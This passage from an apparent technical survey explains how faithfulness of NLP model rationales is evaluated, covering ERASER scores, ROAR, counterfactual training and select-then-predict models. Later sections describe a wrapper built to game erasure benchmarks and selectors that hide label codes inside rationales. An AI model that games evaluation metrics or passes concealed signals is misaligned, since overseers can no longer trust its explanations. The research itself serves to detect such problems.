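where $\varnothing$ is the empty text, and they keep the result between 0 and 1. If the invented classifier gives an empty text 0.30, the null difference is 0.65. The rationale with both phrases then scores 1, and the rationale with one phrase scores about 0.08. On their reversed scale, the sufficiency of the single phrase hardly changes (from 0.98 to 0.97), so the redundancy is still visible. An empty rationale always gets a rescaled sufficiency of 0. When Carton and colleagues applied this to the Wikipedia comments, the human rationales for harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than an empty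 text.

They also tested redundancy more directly by deleting a growing share of a rationale's words at random, from none to all in steps of 5%, and plotting how quickly each score got worse. If the rationale is redundant, its sufficiency gets worse slowly, because the remaining words can still support the prediction. Its comprehensiveness gets worse quickly, because the words dropped from the rationale return to the rest of the text and support the prediction there. Words that support the prediction only in combination give the opposite pattern. Human rationales for film reviews were especially redundant. Those for e-SNLI mostly depended on combinations, as expected for a task where the evidence is a relation between two sentences.

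### Turning word scores into a rationale

Attention, gradients and LIME give every word a score, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a definite set of words to delete or keep. ERASER's simplest solution is to take the $k$ highest-scoring words, where $k$ is the average length of a human rationale in that dataset. By Carton and colleagues' count, that would be about 82 words in a film review and 5 in an e-SNLI pair. The model then runs only three times, on the full text, the text without the rationale, and the rationale alone, which takes less compute than deleting words one by one until the prediction changes.

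The choice of $k$ is arbitrary, though, and a method that does well at 82 words might do badly at 20. So DeYoung and colleagues also used an averaged version, adapted from work on image classifiers in which researchers removed regions of a picture in order of importance. They take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, compute the score for each cut and average the results. Their formula for comprehensiveness is

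$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\big(m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r_k)_j\big)$$

where $|\mathcal B|=5$ is the number of cuts and $r_k$ is the set of words up to cut $k$. The average for sufficiency has the same form, with $m(r_k)_j$ in place of $m(x\setminus r_k)_j$. Papers often call these averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

The invented review shows the effect of averaging. Suppose it has 100 words, each of the two phrases takes up five or six of them, and no other word matters. One method ranks every word of both phrases at the top, and another ranks one phrase at the top and the other in the bottom half. For simplicity, suppose also that the 1% cut has no effect, the 5% cut has the same effect as deleting one phrase, and each later cut has the same effect as deleting every phrase that the method ranked at the top. Both methods score 0.05 at the 5% cut. The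 first method then scores 0.65 at each of the three larger cuts, for an average of (0 + 0.05 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.40. The second stays at 0.05 and averages 0.04. Averaging therefore partly solves the problem of redundant evidence, as long as the method ranks all of that evidence highly.

That calculation divides by 5, as does *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) when it restates the formula. ERASER's version divides by 6 because its sum starts at $k=0$, where the rationale is empty. For comprehensiveness, this only makes every score a sixth smaller, since deleting an empty rationale leaves the input unchanged. For sufficiency, the model runs on an empty text at $k=0$, so the extra term can be large. The term is the same for every method on a given input, so it changes the scores but not the rankings of methods.

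In short texts, several of these cuts may select the same word, which then counts several times in the average. In a 16-word sentence pair, for example, 1% and 5% both come to less than one word and 10% comes to 1.6, so the selection depends on how the software rounds. ferret skips any cut that selects the same words as the one before. It also lets the user choose between deleting words and replacing them with a mask, a symbol that stands for a missing word. Zaidan and colleagues suggested masking in 2007 for models that might perform badly on ungrammatical sentences.

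### Scores for agreement with people

ERASER measures plausibility separately, by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. An exact match would be too strict a requirement, because one extra word rarely changes what a phrase means, so DeYoung and colleagues use three looser scores. All three rely on precision (the share of what the model marked that people also marked) and recall (the share of what people marked that the model also marked). An F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

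- Overlap F1 works on whole phrases. The overlap between two phrases is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either, and the model's phrase counts as correct if its overlap with a human phrase is above 0.5.
- Token F1 ignores phrases and applies precision and recall to individual words.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for methods that score every word. It lowers the cut-off one step at a time, from the highest-scoring word down, and summarises precision and recall over all the cut-offs. A random ranking should get roughly the share of words that people marked.

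Suppose a person highlighted "one of the year's best". If the model highlights "of the year's best film", the two phrases share four of their six distinct words. That overlap of 0.67 counts as a match, and token F1 is 0.8. If the model highlights only "best", the overlap is 0.2, which is too low to count as a match, but token F1 is still 0.33.

DeYoung and colleagues tested the select-then-predict system of Lei and colleagues on the film reviews, with and without training on human rationales. With that training, it had an overlap F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285. Without it, overlap F1 dropped to 0.012 while token F1 rose slightly, to 0.322. The version trained without human rationales picked out many of the right words, but in fragments that people wouldn't recognise as phrases. Both versions scored well below individual human annotators, who had a token F1 of about 0.80 when compared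 with the majority, on both film reviews and e-SNLI.

ERASER scores the rationales of select-then-predict models only on their agreement with human rationales, because DeYoung and colleagues treated such models as faithful by construction.

### What ERASER found

To test methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and ranked its input words by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random. For film reviews and e-SNLI, the classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model, with a recurrent network and an attention layer on top. The F1 score was 0.970 on film reviews and 0.960 on e-SNLI. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are the averaged versions, and those for the random ranking are means over ten runs.

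| Dataset | Ranking of words | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
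| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people, with an AUPRC of 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME, which was hardly better than a random ranking. But LIME was more comprehensive, at 0.187 compared with 0.129 for attention, and deleting the words it picked hurt the prediction most. The two methods therefore rank in opposite orders on plausibility, which is agreement with people, and on this measure of faithfulness.

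The gap does not appear on e-SNLI, where LIME came first on all three scores. Across the seven datasets, attention had the highest AUPRC on five, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six and the best sufficiency on six. However, LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness and sufficiency because its own scores come from deleting words, and Ju and colleagues found that erasure tests favour methods similar to the tests themselves.

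The random rankings are needed to interpret the other scores. Attention's comprehensiveness of 0.105 on e-SNLI is weak evidence of faithfulness because random words scored 0.081. Its sufficiency of 0.583 was worse than random, meaning the classifier lost more confidence when given only the words with the most attention than when given only randomly chosen words. All the sufficiency scores on e-SNLI are poor, probably because the smaller selections contain only a word or two of a short sentence pair, and the classifier needs words from both sentences.

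The longest texts produced the least informative scores. Evidence Inference and BoolQ were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler model, which reached F1 scores of only 0.429 and 0.471. No method had a comprehensiveness above 0.05 on either dataset. Some sufficiency scores were clearly negative, such as −0.154 for LIME on BoolQ, meaning the model was more confident after reading selected words than the whole article. DeYoung and colleagues attributed the small differences between methods to the weakness of the models. If a model has learned little about the task, there may be little for a rationale to identify.

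Human rationales can get low faithfulness scores even when a model has learned the task well. Carton and colleagues scored human rationales on six datasets, four of them from ERASER, with four kinds of model. For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT and the most accurate of the four, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was only 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least one much simpler and less accurate model. A better classifier may well use evidence that people did not think to mark.

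### Comparing different models

All of ERASER's comparisons between attention, gradients and LIME are within a single model, and the scores are much less trustworthy for comparing one model with another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with toy models simple enough to work out by hand. Two of them add up four inputs, all equal to 1, with these weights:

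$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

In models like these, each weight is exactly how much its input matters, so ranking the inputs by weight is a perfectly faithful explanation. Edin and colleagues delete the inputs in that order and average the fall in output over every deletion, not over ERASER's five cuts. The falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for $f_1$, which average 0.75, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for $f_2$, which average 0.90. The second model gets the better score only because most of its weight is on one input.

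Redundancy has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues' third model outputs $0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4)$, where $\lor$ means "or", so either input of a pair is enough, like either of the two phrases in the invented review. No ranking can score above 0.6 for comprehensiveness, because deleting the first input of a pair never changes the output. If "and" replaces "or", so both inputs are necessary, the best possible score is 0.925.

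The same thing happens with real classifiers. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of deletion on a set of very short Yelp reviews to find each model's best and worst possible average scores. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared scores between models, and some concluded that a new kind of training or architecture made models easier to explain.

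Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}$$

For longer texts there are too many orders to try, so Edin and colleagues search for the limits approximately, which took about ten minutes per text at BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens. Rescaling barely affected the ranking of explanation methods within a model, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81 between the rankings before and after on five datasets. The ranking of models changed much more, with τ as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on a set of news articles. Comparisons of methods within a model, like those in ERASER's results, are therefore fairly safe, although Edin and colleagues did not test enough models and tasks to be sure that rescaling never affects them.

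Some differences between models remained after rescaling. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that explanation methods oversimplify how RoBERTa combines words, but they did not test this.

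## Do erasure scores measure what a model relied on?

Researchers who use comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete some words from a text and, if the probability of the predicted class falls, infer that the model relied on those words. But a text with most of its words missing is an out-of-distribution input, so the probability may fall because of the gaps rather than the lost evidence. Researchers have also raised the scores without improving the rationales, and have found cases where the scores rank the same rationales in opposite orders. Erasure scores accurately measure how a model responds to incomplete text. How much can be inferred from them about how it handles complete text depends largely on how it was trained and on what one takes a rationale to mean.

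### Confident answers to broken questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input and rescored the remaining words, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model, asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" from a passage with a confidence of 0.78. When they had cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By ERASER's formula, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, an excellent score.

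This was typical across question answering, natural language inference and questions about images. The reduced questions and hypotheses averaged 2.3 words or fewer, and the models stayed nearly as confident as before. On the reading questions, crowd workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the reduced questions. When workers compared the reduced inputs with inputs cut to the same length at random, their preferences split almost evenly.

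Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. In another example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos". Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. They point out that a heat map with a low score for "Broncos" would be right, because this model doesn't need the word. An erasure result that looks wrong to a person may therefore describe the model accurately. But the scores were also unstable. In a question about a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted. Scores from a heavily cut text are therefore a poor guide to how the model processed the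 original.

### Removing and retraining

The obvious remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by removing pixels from images, but the same argument applies to words. A standard classifier got 76.68% of ImageNet photographs right. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the evidence, so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

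Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds on this result. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top-ranked share, train new classifiers on the altered images (five per setting, to average out chance), and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after random removal. Ordinary gradient scores and two related methods did no better than random removal, while some methods that combine many noisy estimates did better.

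They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which mattered, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

ROAR's main drawback, as Hooker and colleagues admit, is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but a feature can be informative without the original model having used it. If accuracy does not drop, the result is ambiguous, because the ranking may be wrong or the same information may be present elsewhere in the input.

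Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and changed it to handle the redundancy. Suppose a method correctly ranks "great" first in "The movie is great. I really liked it." Once a mask replaces "great", the retrained model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the method appears unfaithful. Recursive ROAR recomputes the word scores after each round of masking and retraining, so a faithful method should find "liked" in the next round. On the diabetes notes from the attention debate, gradient scores were judged faithful only under the recursive version. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently the best, and the results depended on both the model and the task. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that researchers should grade faithfulness separately for each model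 and task.

ROAR's retraining removes one distortion but may introduce others, and it also takes a lot of compute. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) say in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining leaks the correct label, presumably because the choice of words to mask can carry information about it. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

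### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that Hooker and colleagues' argument against out-of-distribution inputs was too weak. They say that if a single trained model becomes less confident when some words in a single text are replaced, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. In their view, asking what would have happened if the model had seen such texts in training is a question about a different model.

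Their own objection is that out-of-distribution inputs make the scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect word scores to reflect what the model learned from its data about those words as evidence, but with these inputs the scores partly reflect other things.

In their example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask. Every word then turns into the same input, a lone mask, and the score for a word $w$ is

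$$m(w)_j - m(\text{mask})_j .$$

The mask never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine the second term. That term depends mostly on the model's prior (what it tends to predict before learning from the data) and on the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, both predict "negative" with probability 0.95 for the input "awful". For the mask alone, the first predicts "negative" with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.25. The comprehensiveness of "awful" is then 0.10 for the first copy and 0.70 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

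The size of this problem depends partly on how one removes words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways:

- delete the word and close the gap, as ERASER does;
- replace the word with a mask;
- replace the vector that stands for the word with zeros;
- keep the word in place but set all attention to it to zero;
- have a language model suggest likely substitutes and combine the classifier's predictions over them.

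They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2 (film review sentences), removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from how they were removed. Accuracy fell least with masks and zero attention. It was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with zero attention, and up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with masks. Substitutes from a language model look the most natural, but accuracy with them was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method.

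### Training on incomplete text

A better way of removing words reduces the problem, but training the model on incomplete texts reduces it much more. In Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training, each text in a training batch appears twice, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, both with the same label. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. Accuracy on whole texts fell by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets, with losses ranging from zero to 1.5 points. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the model that people will use, and it can test a single explanation.

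One might object that a review cut to a few words may no longer support its label. Hase and colleagues reply that a good model will learn to give probabilities that fit the remaining evidence.

Comprehensiveness was often much worse after this training. With one way of choosing words, it fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that when a model has never learned to handle texts with words missing, it is easier to find words whose removal sends the probability to 0 or 1. They argue against preferring the ordinary model as "more easily explained", because its better scores come from behaviour that nobody intended to teach it.

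The remedy is incomplete because real explanations don't pick words at random, and training on real ones would take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that they have removed the influence of the seed. The method also doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

The 2023 paper by Madsen and colleagues goes further by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. They found no loss of accuracy on 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long. They also tested statistically whether the model's internal representations of masked texts resembled those of similarly masked validation texts. Only models trained this way passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that a masked text is in-distribution, because the test can only detect inputs that are out-of-distribution. The method also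 relies on models that learned to fill in masks during pretraining, and does not apply directly to models that generate text word by word.

### Searching for a high score

A computer can evaluate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for any set of words, so it can search for the set with the best score. Hase and colleagues compared search methods with LIME and gradient-based methods, giving each up to 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search, the simplest search method, tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search, which they introduced, runs ten searches in parallel. Each starts from a random set, swaps a word in the set for one outside it, and keeps the change only if the score improves.

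The table gives some of their results for BERT, in percentage points, averaged over several rationale lengths. "Ordinary" refers to ordinary training, and "incomplete" to training that includes incomplete texts.

| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, incomplete | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
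| SNLI | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best of the methods that score each word, scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Random search sees the score of every guess and LIME does not, so this means that a good erasure score is easy to get by optimising for it, not that random guesses are faithful.

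Some researchers see this as an advantage. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that for every such score, a search procedure can find the explanation that scores best, and recommends using that explanation. This is sensible if the score captures what people want from a rationale.

A counting example suggests that erasure scores may not measure what a model relied on. De Cao and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a sequence of digits has more 8s than 1s. When the answer is "more 8s", a search for the fewest digits that preserve it returns a single 8. But they have evidence that the model counts all the 8s and 1s before it decides, so the single 8 leaves out most of what it used. Hase and colleagues reply to this objection that the search met its objective but the objective was wrong, and that anyone who wants the digits the model "used" should define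 that and search for it instead. Their reply defends searching but concedes that a set of words can have a perfect sufficiency score without being what the model relied on.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that erasure scores can improve even when the explanations stay the same. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They built a wrapper around an existing classifier, using a second model to detect whether the input is a whole text, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale. The wrapper sends whole texts to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations do not change. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when the input is a rationale alone and 0 when the input is a text without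 its rationale.

With the wrapper, the comprehensiveness of attention on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4%. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved by only about 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already 86% confident when it read only the rationales.

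The wrapper works because the two scores put together do not depend on the original prediction at all. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so that higher is better, gives

$$\big[m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j\big]-\big[m(x)_j-m(r)_j\big]=m(r)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j .$$

The term for the whole text cancels, leaving only the model's behaviour on two incomplete texts. Anyone who can control that behaviour can push the result close to its maximum of 1.

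Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, which raises the question of how much it matters for honest research. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to do well on it bring real improvements, as with accuracy in image recognition. Scores can also shift without deliberate cheating. Training on incomplete text, an ordinary choice, moved comprehensiveness by up to 24 points. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower version of the problem, in which a score becomes less valid as developers build new systems to do well on it.

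Using a separate model as judge doesn't solve this. EVAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, trains a judge on randomly masked texts, then has it predict the correct label from the rationale alone. It is meant to catch rationales that merely encode the answer, like the one-word rationales Yu and colleagues warned about. Hsia and colleagues tested it with rationales made of the ten words in the review most associated with the predicted label in the training data. These words depend on the classifier only through its answer, yet the judge reached 83.7% accuracy from them, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test.

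### When the scores disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank methods differently when nobody is trying to influence the scores. In ERASER's results for film reviews, gradient scores did better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity.

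Infidelity applies to methods that give every word a number. It treats the numbers as predictions of how far the model's output will fall when the input changes, and averages the squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of word scores, $I$ is a change to the input, and $s$ is the model's output for the predicted class. Lower is better.

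Their proof uses an artificial input with four features, which one can think of as four words. Scaled to probabilities, the model gives the predicted class 1.00 when all four are present. Three explanation methods each pick two words:

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
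| Words 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency ranks words 2 and 3 first because they support the prediction best on their own, while comprehensiveness ranks words 3 and 4 first because removing them almost eliminates the prediction. Neither score is wrong, because they measure different things about the same model.

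Infidelity gives its best score to the method that picked words 1 and 2, the worst pair on both other scores. It is computed here from deletions of single words, which lower the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. This method's word scores match those falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but the falls don't measure the effect of deleting two words together. If each word contributed independently, as the linearity assumption requires, the two words with the largest falls would be the best pair on all three scores. The example shows that reversals can happen, but not how often.

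Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of highlighted words could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it. An evaluator must choose which claim to test, which altered inputs to test it on, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published scores differ only in these choices. On this view, no single score is the correct one, and one settles a disagreement between scores by asking which claim suits the explanation's purpose.

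Their main case is lending. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Scoring each factor by its individual effect doesn't always work either.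 If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so both would score zero.

This account works well for the eight scores, which all compare a model's outputs on different inputs. It helps less with the counting model, where the complaint was that the single 8 misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, and treat this as a dispute about what faithfulness means. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, which is closer to that stricter requirement than to what comprehensiveness or sufficiency measures.

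## Is a model that sees only its rationale faithful by design?

Select-then-predict models use one network, the selector, to pick the rationale and another, the predictor, to make a prediction from it. The predictor learns the task from rationales alone, so short fragments are its ordinary input, and the model avoids the out-of-distribution problem that affects erasure scores. The predictor must use the rationale because it sees nothing else, but the faithfulness of the whole system depends on the selector, which reads the full input. Researchers often considered only the predictor and took such models to need no test of faithfulness.

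### Three ways to train a selector

The system that Lei and colleagues trained on beer reviews predicts a rating between 0 and 1. Its selector gives each word $t$ a probability of selection and then draws $z_t$, which is 1 if the word is in the rationale and 0 if it is not. For a true rating $y$ and a prediction $\tilde y$, a selection costs

$$(\tilde y-y)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

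The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes every selected word. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages scattered selections by penalizing every switch between selected and unselected words. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. The total penalty for selecting ten words from the middle of a review is therefore $14\lambda_1$ if they are consecutive and $50\lambda_1$ if they are all isolated.

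The selector has to learn from this loss alone. Ordinary training relies on the effect of small adjustments, but a word is either selected or not, and a typical review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible selections, too many to try them all. Lei and colleagues therefore used a method similar to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled a few selections per review, computed the loss of each, and adjusted the selector to make low-loss selections more likely. Results from this kind of training can vary a lot from run to run.

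Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that ordinary training can handle. Their selector draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. Many draws therefore come out as exactly 0 or 1, yet small changes to the selector still have a traceable effect on the training loss. When a value falls in between, the predictor receives a scaled-down version of the word. The expected number of selected words has an exact formula, so they could set a target share of the text and let training adjust the penalty to reach it. On palate, the hardest of three aspects of the beer reviews, 89.8% of the selected words came from sentences about palate, compared with 80.5% for their own version of Lei and colleagues'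 system. Both systems selected 7% of the text.

In both systems the selector and the predictor learn together. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the parts separately, in a scheme they called FRESH:

1. Train a classifier on whole texts and use it only to score words, by attention, gradients or any other method.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, up to a fixed length.
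3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The word scores don't have to be faithful to the classifier in step 1, because nobody uses that classifier's predictions. The table gives the average F1 score of the best version of each system, and all the systems use BERT-type models.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | Whole text | Trained together, REINFORCE | Trained together, differentiable masks | Trained separately (FRESH) |
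|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | no result | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored close to the whole-text classifier on most of the datasets. On SST, the REINFORCE system's score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random seed. Jain and colleagues had to cap rationale length in the two older systems, which otherwise tended to select the entire text or none of it.

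They claim only that the rationales are faithful "with respect to" the final classifier, since no other words could have contributed to its prediction. They add that the scheme can't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier used it.

### Rationales as a code

Training rewards getting the label right from a few words, whether or not those words are evidence for it. The one-word rationales that Yu and colleagues imagined, where the word's position gives away the label, meet that goal perfectly. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* they also looked for the problem in a trained system, running Lei and colleagues' method on sentences about the appearance of beers with tight limits on rationale length. The method tended to select colour words. For a positive review that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose "dark-brown/black color".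 Most of these reviews open with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal "positive" and others "negative", and the predictor could learn which meant which. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier that read everything, which suggests that these signals did not work well on new reviews. But colour is some evidence about a beer's appearance, though weak, so the choice of words alone doesn't prove that the selector was signalling.

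Their remedy is a second predictor that reads only the unselected words and tries to guess the label. The selector pays a penalty of

$$\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\},$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's error on the rationale, $L_c$ is the second predictor's error on the leftover words, and $h$ is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the leftovers are clearly less useful than the rationale. A selector that passes on a code and leaves the evidence behind has to pay.

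The test below used another set of beer sentences, with rationales of about eight words. Yu and colleagues also tried giving the selector an extra input, a label that a classifier predicted from the whole text. They expected this to improve accuracy and to make it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words.

| Selection | Accuracy from the rationale (%) | Accuracy from the leftover words (%) |
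|---|---|---|
| Whole text as rationale | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with the second predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with the second predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

When the selector knew the label, its eight-word rationales gave almost the same accuracy as the whole text. But the leftover words were nearly as good, and better than those left by a random selection, so the rationales can have contained little of the evidence and must have worked largely as a signal of the label. Adding the second predictor lowered accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6% and accuracy on the rationale by 1.7 points. An empty remainder gives 51.3%, so a good deal of evidence was still outside the rationale.

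Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, point out a gap in this remedy. A selector could pass on all the evidence and add a code, for instance in the first word or two. The leftover words would then be useless, as the remedy requires, but the predictor could still read the code and ignore the rest of the rationale. The rationale would look better than it did without the remedy, making the problem harder to spot.

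Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much information about the label leaks through the form of a rationale. They call a rationale that leaks in this way a "Trojan explanation" because it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They gave a separate network only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves, and had it guess the system's decision. On IMDb reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH. On AG News, where chance is 25%, it was right 41.4% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method, 42.4% for the differentiable masks and 35.4% for FRESH. Separate training, as in FRESH, seems to reduce the leak, although on Evidence Inference FRESH leaked more than Lei and colleagues' method (38.9% against 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%).

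Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses the pattern. A selector that chose words only for their meaning might produce one too, for example if reviewers tended to put praise at the start and complaints at the end. The probe does show that the design lets a selector pass information to the predictor through the pattern.

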